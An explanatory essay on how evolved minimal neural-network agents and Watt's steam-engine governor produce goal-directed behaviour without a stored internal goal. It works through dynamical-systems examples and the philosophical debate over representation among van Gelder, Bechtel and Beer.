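# Goal-directed behaviour without an internal goal: evolved minimal agents and the dynamics of brain, body and environment

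## Goals, attractors and evolved neural networks

Goal-directed behaviour brings about a particular state of affairs even when the starting point changes or something gets in the way. The usual explanation is that the system contains a goal, meaning an internal description of the target, and acts to close the gap between that target and the present situation. Thermostats work like this. But since the 1990s Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, and other researchers have built systems for which this explanation is at least doubtful. They evolve very small neural networks in a computer, connect each one to a simulated body, and analyse the result with dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change over time according to fixed rules. Several of these agents reach a target and hold it, although nobody has found a part of the network that stands for the target.

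The results bear on an old debate in cognitive science about whether minds work by manipulating internal representations, and on newer work in AI, where researchers look for goals as localized parts of much larger trained networks. In both fields, people can talk past one another because "goal" and "represent" each have several meanings. A case simple enough to solve by hand helps to distinguish these meanings.

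### The outward marks of a goal

The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel tried to define goal-directedness without looking inside the system, using two marks that Bedau sets out and then argues against in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. The first is equifinality, which Nagel called "plasticity". The system can reach the same end from different starting points and by different paths. The second is persistence, which means that, within limits, the system adjusts when something threatens to keep it from that end. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, trace the same pair to Nagel and to a 1950 book by Sommerhoff. Bedau's example is the water content of mammals' blood, which stays near 90 per cent. When the animal drinks or sweats, the kidneys change the rate at which they remove water, the muscles change the rate at which they release it, and the concentration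 returns to its usual level.

Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, explains both marks by treating a goal as an attractor, a state or cycle that the system approaches from nearby states and returns to after small disturbances. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system ends there. Equifinality follows because every path that starts in the basin leads to the same attractor. Persistence also follows, as long as no disturbance pushes the system out of the basin.

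A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any side, and does so again when someone flicks it. It therefore has both marks of goal-directed behaviour, but hardly anyone would say it has a goal. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring several independent variables, and Bedau examines the possible readings of this requirement in turn. If the system must depend on at least two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature qualifies, though it is no more goal-directed than an ordinary pendulum. If two independent forces must restore the system, a steel bob swinging over a magnet qualifies. If the two forces must also be coordinated, the kidneys and muscles no longer qualify, because each responds only to the blood and not to the other. Bedau concludes that the attempt fails because it tries to do without any notion of value.

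Babcock and McShea accept that the marble is minimally goal-directed, and hold that guidance always comes from a field outside the guided thing, as the earth's magnetic field guides a sea turtle to the beach where it hatched. *Living systems are targeted* (2025) disputes this view. Heylighen requires an attractor far from equilibrium, which rules out a marble at rest. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, also keep attractors, but tie them to how an organism maintains itself, so that the behaviour can succeed or fail.

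Most of this dispute can be left open when discussing the evolved agents. The marble shows equifinality and persistence, but nobody supposes that it contains a description of the bottom of the bowl. These two properties alone therefore do not justify inferring that a system stores its target internally.

### A light-seeker with no memory

Take an agent that lives on a line. Its position is x. It has one light sensor a distance d to its right, at x + d, and another the same distance to its left, at x − d. A lamp stands at s, and the light at any point u is

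I(u) = exp(−(u − s)²/2),

which equals 1 at the lamp and falls off on both sides. The agent's velocity is the difference between its two readings, multiplied by a constant k:

dx/dt = k[I(x + d) − I(x − d)].

The agent has no other parts, so it has no memory or map and does not register its own position. If the lamp is at 0 and the agent is at 1, with k = 1 and d = 0.5, the right sensor, at 1.5, reads 0.32 and the left sensor, at 0.5, reads 0.88. The difference is −0.56, so the agent moves left, towards the lamp.

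To see that this works in general, write e = x − s for the distance from the lamp, counted positive on the right. Multiplying out the squares in the two exponentials gives

de/dt = −2k · exp(−(e² + d²)/2) · sinh(ed).

The exponential is always positive. The function sinh (the hyperbolic sine) has the same sign as whatever stands in its brackets, and vanishes only at zero. So for positive k the agent moves left whenever it is to the right of the lamp, moves right whenever it is to the left, and stands still only at x = s. This makes x = s a stable fixed point, which is the simplest kind of attractor. Close to the lamp sinh(ed) is nearly ed, the e² in the exponent hardly matters, and the equation reduces to

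de/dt ≈ −2kd · exp(−d²/2) · e.

With k = 1 and d = 0.5, the factor in front of e is −exp(−0.125), or about −0.88. Small errors therefore shrink at a rate of about 0.88 per unit time, and about 41 per cent of the error remains after one unit.

The state space of a system is the set of all states it can be in, with one dimension for each variable. In this example only x varies, so the state space is a line. A transient is the path a system follows before it reaches an attractor, if it ever does, such as the agent's trip to the lamp. The basin of attraction is the entire line in theory, but much smaller in practice. Starting one unit away, the agent gets within a tenth of a unit of the lamp in about three units of time. Starting five units away, where the two readings differ by only 0.00004, it takes more than five thousand units of time to get equally close. Noise in any real sensor would hide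 such a small difference.

Suppose the agent is at rest at the lamp, at 0, and the lamp is then moved to 2. This changes nothing in the agent, including k and d, but the right sensor now reads 0.32 and the left one 0.04, so the agent moves right and comes to rest at 2.

Reversing the sign of k makes the same agent flee the lamp. The point x = s is still a fixed point, but small errors now grow, so the attractor has become a repeller. *The dynamics of perception and action* (2006) applies these terms to people braking a vehicle or bouncing a ball on a racquet, where attractors correspond to stable solutions of the task and repellers to states that people avoid. The sign of k therefore determines whether the agent seeks or avoids light, but k does not indicate where the lamp is.

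A bifurcation is a qualitative change in a system's attractors as a parameter varies, such as one attractor giving way to two. One occurs when a second lamp, as bright as the first, is added and gradually moved away from it. While the lamps are less than about 2.09 units apart, the agent (still with k = 1 and d = 0.5) has a single attractor, at the midpoint between them. When they are further apart, the midpoint is a repeller with one attractor on either side. Although the agent's wiring is the same in both arrangements, an observer who had seen only the first might well credit it with the goal of standing between lamps, while one who had seen only the second would say that it goes to the nearer lamp.

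The attractor belongs to the coupled system of network, body and environment, in which sensor readings change the movement, which in turn changes the readings. The decoupled network is the network alone, with its sensory input removed or held constant. The light-seeker's controller consists of a subtraction and a multiplication. If its two readings are held constant at different values, the light-seeker drifts at a steady speed forever. If they are held equal, it stays where it is. In neither case is there a place it returns to after a push.

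### An agent with a stored target

Compare this with an agent that obeys

dx/dt = −a(x − r),

where a is a positive constant and r is a number that the agent holds in memory. This one does have its target inside it. It takes a reading of its own position, subtracts that from r, and moves in proportion to what is left. The part that subtracts a current reading from a stored target value and passes on the difference is a comparator, and the stored value is its setpoint. A thermostat compares the room temperature with the number on the dial; cruise control compares the car's speed with the speed the driver chose. Cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals, took its notion of a goal largely from devices of this kind. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* defines control systems by their having goals, states of affairs that they achieve and maintain in spite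 of obstacles. Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021), in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, bring in reference levels (their term for setpoints) together with negative feedback, the arrangement in which a deviation sets off a change that opposes it.

If a is 0.88 and r is the position of the lamp, nobody could tell the two agents apart near the lamp by watching them or pushing them. Both have negative feedback and the outward marks of goal-directed behaviour, and they return to the same attractor at nearly the same rate. Moving the lamp or switching it off reveals the difference. When the lamp moves, the light-seeker follows it, while the other agent keeps returning to r unless another mechanism updates r. When the lamp is switched off, the light-seeker stops where it is, while the other agent continues to r in the dark. Adding 1 to r also shifts the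 second agent's endpoint by exactly 1, whereas the light-seeker has no such number to change.

The light-seeker also makes a comparison, since its equation subtracts one present reading from another, but neither reading is a record of where the agent ought to be. One could argue that the agent also compares the difference with zero, and that zero is therefore its setpoint. This isn't exactly false. If someone subtracted a constant of 0.1 from the difference before it reached the motor, the agent would stop about 0.11 units to the left of the lamp, wherever the lamp stood, and the constant would be a setpoint for a difference in brightness rather than for a place. But the agent as described has no such constant, so the zero corresponds to nothing in it that one could find and alter. Even if the agent had one, the constant would contain no information about the lamp's position.

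### Correlating with something and standing in for it

People who search a network for a goal usually begin with correlations. They may train a probe, a classifier or regression that predicts some quantity from the network's internal activity, and test how well it predicts. That leaves the question of how much a good probe would prove.

If the light-seeker had an extra neuron that summed the two readings but had no output connections, the neuron's activity would rise as the agent neared the lamp and peak when it arrived. A probe could decode the agent's distance from the lamp very accurately from this activity. But deleting the neuron would not change the agent's behaviour, because the neuron's activity correlates with the distance without affecting anything else.

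It is harder to say whether the difference between the two readings represents the lamp. The difference correlates with the agent's displacement from the lamp (within about one unit on either side, each value corresponds to exactly one displacement), and the agent steers by it. But a state that stands in for something takes over part of the role that the thing itself would otherwise play, most clearly when the thing is absent. The stored r does this when it brings the second agent to the right spot in the dark, whereas the difference signal vanishes when the lamp goes out. Under a weaker definition, which requires only that a state carry information about a thing and guide action towards it, the signal represents the direction of the lamp. Measuring the agent cannot settle which definition to use, because both sides agree on all the facts about it. In what follows, "goal representation" is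 used in the stricter sense, to mean an internal state that stands in for the target and that the system uses to steer towards it.

Beer treats as open the question of when we would want to say that an internal state represents something, and he organized a talk, *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, around it. In another talk with the same title, he described information theory, the usual tool for measuring correlations of this sort, and dynamical systems theory as two mathematical lenses, either of which can be applied to any system. On that view, finding high information is compatible with finding attractors, and neither shows by itself that a state stands in for anything.

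### Networks that evolve

The light-seeker is too simple to be of much interest in itself, and a human being chose its wiring. The agents in the literature mostly run on a continuous-time recurrent neural network, or CTRNN, in which each neuron's activity follows a differential equation. "Recurrent" means that the connections can form loops. *Reinforcement Learning for Central Pattern Generation in Dynamical Recurrent Neural Networks* takes the standard form from Beer:

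τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(yⱼ + θⱼ) + Iᵢ, with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here yᵢ is the state of neuron i, and dyᵢ/dt is its rate of change. The time constant τᵢ sets how slowly the neuron responds. The term −yᵢ is a leak that, without any input, makes the state decay towards zero, with about 37 per cent of it remaining after a time τᵢ. The sum runs over all the neurons j in the network, each with an output σ(yⱼ + θⱼ). The bias θⱼ shifts the point at which the neuron switches on, and the logistic function σ keeps the output between 0 and 1. The weight wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, positive if it excites and negative if it inhibits. Iᵢ is the input from outside the network, normally from the sensors. *Imitation by social interaction?*, which follows Beer's approach, describes such a network as only "roughly analogous" to one made of real neurons.

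Even one neuron of this kind can have memory. With a self-excitatory weight of 6, a bias of −3, a time constant of 1 and zero input, it has two attractors, near 0.4 and near 5.6, whose basins are separated by the value 3. If the input rises above about 0.42, the lower attractor disappears in a bifurcation. The neuron's state then moves to the upper attractor and stays close to it when the input returns to zero. The equation therefore allows a stored setpoint. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Central Pattern Generation in Dynamical Recurrent Neural Networks*, CTRNNs can in principle approximate the trajectories of any smooth dynamical system, including systems with comparators. Finding out whether a particular network contains a comparator requires examining its internal workings.

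That example treated the input as a parameter, a common way to study such networks. *Neurodynamics in the Sensorimotor Loop* states the assumption behind this approach, which is that the sensor signals change slowly enough for the network always to have time to settle. One can then map the attractors at each fixed input and follow how they change as the input changes. This method is called the quasistatic approximation. When the input changes faster than the network can settle, the network spends its time in transients, and the map shows only which attractor it is heading toward at each moment.

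Small networks are also easier to analyse. According to *An Investigation of the Dynamical Transitions in Harmonically Driven Random Networks*, researchers have worked out the bifurcations analytically for networks of fewer than ten neurons, but have to rely mainly on numerical simulation for networks of hundreds.

A network of five neurons, each connected to every neuron including itself, has 25 weights, 5 biases and 5 time constants, not counting its connections to sensors and motors. A genetic algorithm finds values for all of these parameters. It treats each list of values as a genome and starts with a population of random genomes. It turns each genome into a network, connects the network to the simulated body, runs the agent from a number of starting positions, and scores how well it did the task, for instance by how close to the lamp it finished. Genomes with better scores leave more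 copies in the next generation. The algorithm changes some of the copied values at random, often swaps stretches between two parents, and repeats the process. *Sources of predictive information in dynamical neural networks*, like most of this work, uses such a procedure to set the network's parameters until the agent can do its task.

Only the score guides evolution. The scoring program uses the lamp's position but never passes it to the network, and the procedure neither requires a comparator nor rules one out. The choice of trials can still affect whether one evolves. If the lamp stood in the same place every time and the network could sense its own position, an agent with a stored r would score as well as a light-seeker. If the lamp moves from trial to trial, a fixed r is useless, and evolution will favour either an agent that responds directly to the light or one that locates the lamp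 and stores its position.

*Self-Optimization in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* reports that the network of an evolved agent often has only a single attractor, yet the agent's behaviour is rich because the coupling to body and world keeps reshaping the network's dynamics as the agent moves. A study of the decoupled network would miss most of these dynamics.

### Two coupled systems

The general framework comes from Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*. The agent is one dynamical system and the environment is another. Write A for the state of the agent and E for the state of the environment, and the idea takes this form:

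dA/dt = F(A, S(E)) and dE/dt = G(E, M(A)).

F and G are the laws by which each system would change. S turns the state of the environment into sensory input, and M turns the state of the agent into motor action. Neither equation can be solved without the other, so in general the two systems are jointly responsible for the behaviour, and it makes little sense to ask which produced it. In the light-seeker, A is empty because the controller has no state that lasts from one moment to the next.

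Some agents suit their surroundings and others don't. Beer calls this adaptive fit and characterizes it as a constraint on the trajectories of the coupled system. For the light-seeker, the constraint might be that an agent starting anywhere within one unit of the lamp must come within a tenth of a unit of it in three units of time and stay there. The agent does this with k = 1 and d = 0.5, but fails with k = −1, or with k = 1 and a start five units away. In this scheme the goal appears in the constraint, which is a condition on the joint paths of agent and environment. An experimenter can write the condition down and a genetic algorithm can score it, but the agent only needs to satisfy it, not contain it.

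The agent with the stored r fits the framework just as well, and it satisfies the same constraint whenever r is right, so fitting the framework does not show that an agent works without a stored target. Beer makes a more general point in *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, where he argues that the bare mathematical idea of a dynamical system is too weak to be a scientific theory of anything. Finding out whether a given agent works without a stored target requires building it and analysing how it works. Beer did this in 1995 with a legged agent that walks, and afterwards with agents guided by simple vision, one of which catches circles and avoids diamonds. Fitzpatrick, in *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, describes that programme as a way to get empirical data on the role of representation.

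Others at the time made much stronger claims based on the mathematics. *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* quotes Tim van Gelder and Robert Port, who held that the cognitive system is the nervous system, body and environment together, and that dynamical and computational systems are "fundamentally different kinds of systems". Van Gelder's favourite example was the governor of a steam engine rather than a network.

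## The steam-engine governor and the claim that it represents nothing

A governor keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. An engine that powers looms slows down when someone connects another loom and speeds up when the boiler pressure rises, so the governor has to adjust the steam supply for both. James Watt adapted a mechanism from windmills to do this. In a 1995 article, *What might cognition be, if not computation?*, van Gelder argued that this mechanism controls the engine without representing anything, and that cognition may work in a similar way.

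### From flywheel to valve

The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle. Two hinged arms hang from the spindle, each with a metal ball at its end. The faster the spindle turns, the further the balls swing out and up. A linkage joins the arms to a throttle valve in the steam pipe. When the engine speeds up, the arms rise and close the valve, which reduces the steam supply, and when it slows down, they sink and open the valve, which increases it.

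Van Gelder describes the arms with an equation that he took from a textbook, and that goes back to James Clerk Maxwell's analysis of 1868:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt.

Here θ is the angle between each arm and the vertical, and ω is the speed of the engine. The spindle turns at nω, where n is the gear ratio. The other constants are the arm length l, the acceleration due to gravity g, and a friction constant r.

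The first term on the right comes from the rotation. A ball at angle θ travels in a circle of radius l sin θ, which gives it an outward acceleration of (nω)² l sin θ. Only the part along the ball's arc, a fraction cos θ, can raise the arm, and dividing by l turns it into an angular acceleration. The second term comes from gravity in the same way, with a fraction sin θ of its downward pull lying along the arc. The last term is friction at the hinges, which opposes the arm's motion. Without it, the arms would swing about their resting angle forever.

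Now suppose that someone disconnects the valve and keeps the engine speed fixed. When the arms are at rest, their velocity and acceleration are both zero, which leaves

sin θ [(nω)² cos θ − g/l] = 0.

The arms can hang straight down, with θ = 0, or they can rest where the bracket is zero:

cos θ = g/(l n² ω²).

A cosine can't exceed 1, so this raised angle exists only when (nω)² is greater than g/l. At lower speeds the arms hang. At higher speeds hanging becomes a repeller and the raised angle is an attractor. This change is a bifurcation with engine speed as the parameter. The raised angle attracts because cos θ shrinks as the arm rises. The bracket is therefore negative above that angle, where the arm sinks, and positive below it, where the arm climbs.

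With arms 30 centimetres long, the threshold is about 55 turns of the spindle per minute. The arms settle at 23 degrees at 57 turns per minute, 34 degrees at 60 and 41 degrees at 63. A five per cent change in speed therefore moves them 7 to 11 degrees, which is more than enough to work a valve.

### Where the target speed is

Once the valve is back in place, the engine speed changes too. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, writes the engine's own equation as

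I dω/dt = P₁ − P,

where I is the rotational inertia, P₁ is the torque from the steam and P is the opposing torque from the load. The linkage makes the steam torque depend on the arms. In simplified notation, P₁ = c + α cos θ, where α measures how steeply the steam supply falls as the arms rise, and c is an offset that depends on how the mechanic has set up the linkage. This closes the loop, because speed moves the arms, the arms move the valve, and the steam changes the speed.

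The engine holds a steady speed when P₁ equals P, so that cos θ = (P − c)/α. The arms are also at rest, so cos θ must equal g/(l n² ω²) as well. Setting the two expressions equal gives the speed at which the engine settles:

ω = √[αg / (l n² (P − c))].

Every term on the right is the load, gravity, or a feature of the arms, gears and linkage. A mechanic who wants a faster engine can fit shorter arms or change the gears, but will not find a part that stores the desired speed. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, the same governor with the same load and steam supply would settle at about 41 per cent of its speed on Earth. A controller that counted turns against a clock and compared the count with a stored number would keep the engine at the same speed in both places.

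The equation also shows that the governor doesn't keep the speed constant. If c is zero and the spindle makes 60 turns per minute under the usual load, a ten per cent heavier load slows it to about 57. Weinberger explains that some drop is unavoidable because the arms both sense the speed and adjust the valve. The valve can stay further open only if the arms hang lower, and they hang lower only if the engine runs slower. On this account, the governor mainly matches the supply of steam to the load.

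Textbooks obscure this by writing the linkage equation with a "desired" speed and a "desired" arm angle. These symbols look like setpoints, but they are a convenience and don't refer to any part of the machine. The required angle and steam torque both change with the load, and the changes cancel when one solves for the resting speed.

Unlike the Watt governor, cruise control in a car adds up past deviations from the desired speed and includes the running total in its correction. The total stops changing only when the deviation is zero, so the car returns to the same speed on a hill as on the flat. Weinberger concludes that such a controller has to keep track of its setpoint internally, while the Watt governor has nothing inside it that corresponds to one. The equations alone don't show what physical form the cruise control's setpoint takes, but it must measure the deviations against something.

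### Van Gelder's case against representation

Van Gelder contrasted Watt's governor with an imagined computational one. The computational governor measures the speed of the flywheel and compares it with the desired speed. If they differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates how much the pressure and then the valve setting should change, adjusts the valve and starts again. Wheeler, who defended an early version of van Gelder's argument, lists the parts this would take in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers* (1993), including a pressure meter and an executive to keep the operations in order. These parts would pass each other values for speed or pressure. Watt's device passes no such values and has no separate stages of measuring, calculating and acting.

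One could object that van Gelder made his computational governor needlessly elaborate. Wheeler replies that even a simpler one would have to manipulate representations to count as computational. The objector needs to show that Watt's own device manipulates representations.

Van Gelder denies that the arm angle represents the engine's speed, although it is the obvious candidate for a representation. He accepts that a representation is a state that stands in for something else and so enables a system to behave appropriately towards it, but he gives four reasons why the angle isn't one. First, standard explanations of the governor never mention representations, so the notion has no explanatory use here. Second, a correlation between angle and speed would not be sufficient. Third, the two aren't even properly correlated, because the arms lag behind whenever the speed is changing, which is exactly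 when the governor matters. His deepest reason is that angle and speed are "at all times both determined by, and determining, each other's behavior", a relationship he considers too subtle for the notion of representation.

Wheeler restates this last point in terms of coupled systems. Engine speed is a state variable of the engine but a parameter of the governor. The arm angle is a state variable of the governor and, through the valve, sets a parameter of the engine. Because the angle both affects the speed and is affected by it, it fails any test of representation that requires one-way causation.

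### Bechtel's reply

The philosopher William Bechtel answered these arguments in 1998, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*. His account of representation has three components: the thing represented, the state that carries information about it, and a user that relies on that state. In the governor, these are the flywheel's speed, the angle of the arms, and the valve. The flywheel's speed cannot open or close the valve directly, so Watt added the spindle and arms to convert it into a form the linkage could use. Anyone who explains the governor to a beginner has to point this out, whether or not they use the word "representation".

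Bechtel's other replies follow from the role of the user. He agrees that correlation is not enough for representation, but says that the valve's use of the angle supplies the rest. In his view, the arms misrepresent the speed when they lag, and any good theory of representation should allow for this. Here he relies on the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who holds that a state can represent something even if the two rarely or never vary together. By her account, a radiation alarm that had only ever gone off by mistake would still represent leaks. As for reciprocity, Bechtel sees no reason why one thing cannot stand in for another while helping to change it.

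Two interventions help to judge between them. If someone lifts the arms by hand while the engine is running at its usual speed, the valve closes and the engine slows down, as if it had been running too fast. If someone clamps the arms and adds a loom to the engine's load, the speed falls but the valve stays where it is. The valve therefore responds to speed only through the angle of the arms, as Bechtel claims. This also weakens the argument from lag, because the valve still follows the arms during the lag.

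Still, the lag has consequences that nobody would discover by saying that the angle stands in for the speed. If one linearizes the arm and engine equations around the resting speed, it turns out that the engine returns to that speed after a small disturbance only if

r I ω > 2α cos θ.

With too little friction, too light a flywheel or too steep a linkage, the arms respond too late and the valve overcorrects, so the speed oscillates instead of settling, which engineers call hunting. But when the valve is disconnected and the speed is fixed, any friction will eventually bring the arms to rest. The coupled system can therefore lack an attractor that the arms have by themselves. Van Gelder is right that understanding this requires the mathematics of coupling, but that mathematics applies whether or not one calls the angle a representation, so it doesn't show that the angle represents nothing.

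Bechtel's criterion is easy to meet, however. The difference between the light-seeker's two readings would also meet it, since that difference carries information about the lamp's direction and the motor uses it. The arm angle does worse on the stricter definition, under which a state must be able to take over the role of what it represents. If the drive to the spindle breaks, the arms drop, the valve opens wide and the engine races. The governor retains no information about the speed once the connection is gone. Bechtel calls the angle a very low-level representation, and he credits the dynamicists with making people ask whether a given behaviour needs a higher-level one.

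Both men are also arguing about the engine's *current* speed. Even if Bechtel is right on every point, the angle represents at most that speed, not a goal. The target speed would still depend on the arms, gears, linkage and load together.

### Dividing the system into parts and steps

Van Gelder also argued that the governor's operation is smooth and continuous, so any division of it into steps in which one representation turns into another would be arbitrary. Bechtel replied that the governor can be decomposed into flywheel, arms and valve, each of which works on a different physical principle. These claims are compatible, since van Gelder was writing about stages in time and Bechtel about components in space. Wheeler, although he sides with van Gelder, accepts that the governor can be decomposed in some sense.

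Weinberger and Allen (2022) later criticised the equations themselves in *Static-Dynamic Hybridity in Dynamical Models of Cognition*, published in *Philosophy of Science*. They point out that van Gelder treats engine speed as a fixed parameter in the equation for the arms, although the governor's purpose is to change that speed. The speed becomes a variable only in a further equation, which he leaves as a sketch. Holding engine speed fixed as an input is the quasistatic approximation, which Beer also applies to evolved agents. A modeller who does this has already separated the governor from the engine and assumed that the linkage between arms and valve is rigid enough to act instantly. Weinberger and Allen conclude that smooth curves in a model don't show that the system has no natural divisions.

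The criticism applies more to how people analyse the equations than to the equations themselves.

The condition for hunting comes from solving for the arms and the engine together, with angle and speed both changing throughout. Modellers can instead treat one quantity as already adjusted to the other. Weinberger and Allen let the speed follow the arms without delay, whereas Weinberger's later paper assumes that the arms have already adjusted to the speed. How well such a simplification works depends on the machine as well as on the modeller's choice. The later one works well for an engine with a heavy flywheel, whose speed changes slowly. But it removes the lag, and with it any possibility of hunting, so it would mislead someone designing an engine with a light flywheel.

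### Beer's later view

Van Gelder later generalized his view in *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (1998), which defends the slogan "cognitive agents are dynamical systems" as an open empirical hypothesis and a substantive alternative to the view that they are computers. The governor shows that the slogan is not very informative by itself. Watt's device is a dynamical system, although van Gelder never claimed that it was cognitive. The imagined computational governor is also a dynamical system in the broad mathematical sense, since its stored values and its valve change over time according to fixed rules.

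Beer has since distanced himself from the slogan, although his own agents are among the best-known examples of the dynamical approach. In *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, he complains that the bare idea is too weak to be a theory of anything, and that dynamical approaches are too varied to fall under a single "dynamical hypothesis". He sketches a more specific framework that combines dynamics with other ideas, including embodiment, ecological psychology, artificial life and neuroethology (the study of how nervous systems produce natural behaviour).

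Gregoromichelaki and Mills (2025), in *Process and Dynamics in AI and Language Use*, read Beer as doubting that cognitive systems simply *are* dynamical systems, and worry that this could reduce dynamics to a useful way of describing them. They would rather treat processes as the basic constituents of reality and stability as what needs explaining. But a metaphysics that applies to everything applies equally to both governors, so it cannot help to distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires analysing the parts of a particular mechanism, and Gregoromichelaki and Mills report that Beer advises starting with the simplest forms of cognition and working upwards.

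## Walking agents with and without feedback from the body

The legged agent in Beer's 1995 article only has to walk, so its attractor is a cycle of steps rather than a place like the lamp. Walking is still a good test case because an experimenter can cut the signal from the body back to the network and see whether the steps continue.

### One leg and its sensor

The agent's leg has a single joint with the body and a foot that is either up or down. Torque at the joint pushes the body along when the foot is down and swings the leg through the air when the foot is up. A sensor measures the angle between leg and body. A CTRNN controls the foot and the swing in both directions, and a genetic algorithm scores the network by how far the body travels forward. A leg can push only so far before it overstretches, so the agent has to repeatedly plant the foot, pull the leg back, lift the foot and bring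 the leg forward.

Beer evolved controllers under three conditions. Those that always had a working angle sensor became reflexive pattern generators, which depend on the sensor for their rhythm. Without its signal, their neurons settle into a steady state and the stepping stops. Those that evolved with no sensor became central pattern generators, which step at their own pace whatever the leg is doing. Those whose sensor worked only some of the time became mixed pattern generators, which keep stepping without the signal but walk better with it because it adjusts the timing of their rhythm. In *Evolution and analysis of mixed mode neural networks for walking*, Gallagher later analysed nearly 400 single-leg controllers that had evolved with unreliable sensors, in bodies whose physical properties could change.

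Although the rhythm of a central controller comes from the network, the rhythm of a reflexive controller does not come from the body alone, as a leg with only one neuron shows.

### How a network that settles can drive a walk

Take the neuron with two attractors from earlier, with its self-weight of 6 and bias of −3, and let the leg angle φ be its input. The angle is in radians and positive when the leg points forward. When the neuron's output is above one half, the foot is down and the leg sweeps back; otherwise the foot is up and the leg swings forward. With v as the leg's top speed, this gives

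dy/dt = −y + 6σ(y − 3) + φ and dφ/dt = v[1 − 2σ(y − 3)].

A phase portrait is a picture of the state space with arrows showing the direction in which the state moves from each point. For one neuron, with the leg held still, it is a line with arrows. If the leg is more than about 24 degrees forward, all the arrows lead to one attractor, at which the neuron is on, and if it is more than 24 degrees back, they lead to one at which the neuron is off. At angles in between, both attractors exist, and the neuron goes to the one whose basin contains its current state.

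None of these portraits can contain a cycle. At a fixed angle, each value of y has only one arrow, so the state can't rise through a value and later fall back through it.

Suppose the leg is free to move and starts well forward with the neuron on. The foot is down and the leg sweeps back. Halfway through, the "off" attractor also exists, but the neuron is in the basin of the "on" attractor and stays on. When the leg is somewhat past 24 degrees back, the "on" attractor disappears in a bifurcation. The neuron switches off, the foot lifts, and the leg swings forward until the "off" attractor disappears and the neuron switches on again. The coupled system has one resting point, with the leg vertical and the neuron half on, but any small push away from it grows, so the system settles into the cycle.

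Cutting the sensor in mid-stride leaves the neuron in one of its two resting states, or attractors. If the foot was down, the leg runs back as far as it can go and stays there. If the foot was up, the leg stays stretched out in front. Either way the agent stops walking, although the neuron works as before, because the leg's movement was what switched the neuron between its attractors.

The leg can keep swinging even without the two attractors if it has some inertia. Reducing the self-weight to 3 and changing the bias to −1.5 leaves the neuron with a single attractor at every fixed angle. The leg's angular acceleration is now k[1 − 2σ(y − 1.5)] − dφ/dt, where k is the strength of the motor. Linearizing around the resting point shows that it is stable only when k is below 0.625. With a stronger motor, the leg overshoots because the neuron lags behind it, and it keeps swinging. This is the same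 effect as hunting in the steam engine, which engineers try to eliminate but a walking agent can use.

In a CTRNN, removing the angle signal gives the network the same input as a leg fixed at zero degrees. A larger network could settle at that input and oscillate at another, so disconnecting the signal once doesn't establish that the network has no rhythm of its own. The experimenter needs to hold the signal at many values across the leg's range. A network that keeps oscillating when disconnected may still take its timing from the leg whenever the leg is connected, as the mixed controllers do.

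Biologists do a version of this test by cutting the sensory nerves from an insect's legs. According to *Flexible Spiking CPGs for Online Manipulation During Hexapod Walking*, the results differ between species, with stick insects depending heavily on feedback, cockroaches relying more on rhythms from the nervous system, and locusts falling in between.

### Walking to a falling object

*Evolution and Analysis of Dynamical Neural Networks for Agents Integrating Vision, Locomotion* (Gallagher and Beer, 1999) describes a one-legged walker that has to be underneath falling square objects, 10 units wide, when they arrive. The agent has 15 proximity sensors that fan out upwards, two leg-angle sensors and 22 neurons, and it can step left or right. The genetic algorithm minimized the squared horizontal distance by which the agent missed the object, averaged over six trials, with objects starting 10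 to 110 units to one side.

On 2,000 random trials, the best three agents had average squared errors of 9.19, 33.42 and 6.87, or typical misses of about 3, 6 and 3 units. Four of the five evolved agents wait with the foot raised and the leg swinging in the air, step towards an object when one appears, and resume swinging once they are under it. The fifth, which is the least successful, paces back and forth while it waits.

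Gallagher and Beer removed neurons from the best agent one after another to find which produced the rhythm. The rhythm came mainly from two motor neurons, one for each direction of swing, together with the leg-angle sensors. Feedback from the leg pushed the two neurons back and forth between two fixed-point attractors, much as in the one-neuron leg.

The agent steers by lowering its foot at the right moments. Only five of the fifteen proximity sensors respond to objects: the central one, the outermost pair and another pair close to the centre. When an object crosses one of the side sensors, it switches off an interneuron that keeps the foot up. This interneuron is locked to the rhythm of the leg, and the sensor can switch it off only while the leg is swinging towards the object's side, so the resulting step goes the right way. When the object reaches the central sensor, the sensor inhibits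 both motor neurons, and the foot can no longer reach the threshold for coming down.

The agent might sometimes seem to an onlooker to hesitate, because some of its sensors are insensitive. When a step leaves the object in the gap between two working sensors, the agent pauses, swinging its leg, until the object has fallen far enough to cross one of them.

The central sensor is the best candidate for something in this agent that represents its destination. But the sensor is inactive until the agent arrives, so it can't guide the earlier steps, and it holds no record of where the object is. Its position in the middle of the array makes the agent stop underneath the object. Someone who deleted the sensor would probably find that the agent no longer stopped properly, and might wrongly conclude that the sensor represented the goal.

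### Robots that circle the middle of an arena

In *Analysing Recurrent Dynamical Networks Evolved for Robot Control* (Husbands, Harvey and Cliff, 1993), a group at the University of Sussex evolved simulated two-wheeled robots to reach the centre of a round arena. Each robot starts at a random spot close to the wall. At every moment it scores exp(−s|r|²), where r is the vector from the centre to the robot and s is a constant, so time near the wall adds almost nothing to its score. The score doesn't use any sensor readings.

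The networks are not CTRNNs. Each unit sums its excitatory inputs, adds random noise of up to ±0.1, halves the result and limits it to between 0 and 1. Separate "veto" connections can shut off a unit's output completely. Evolution can change the number of units as well as the wiring.

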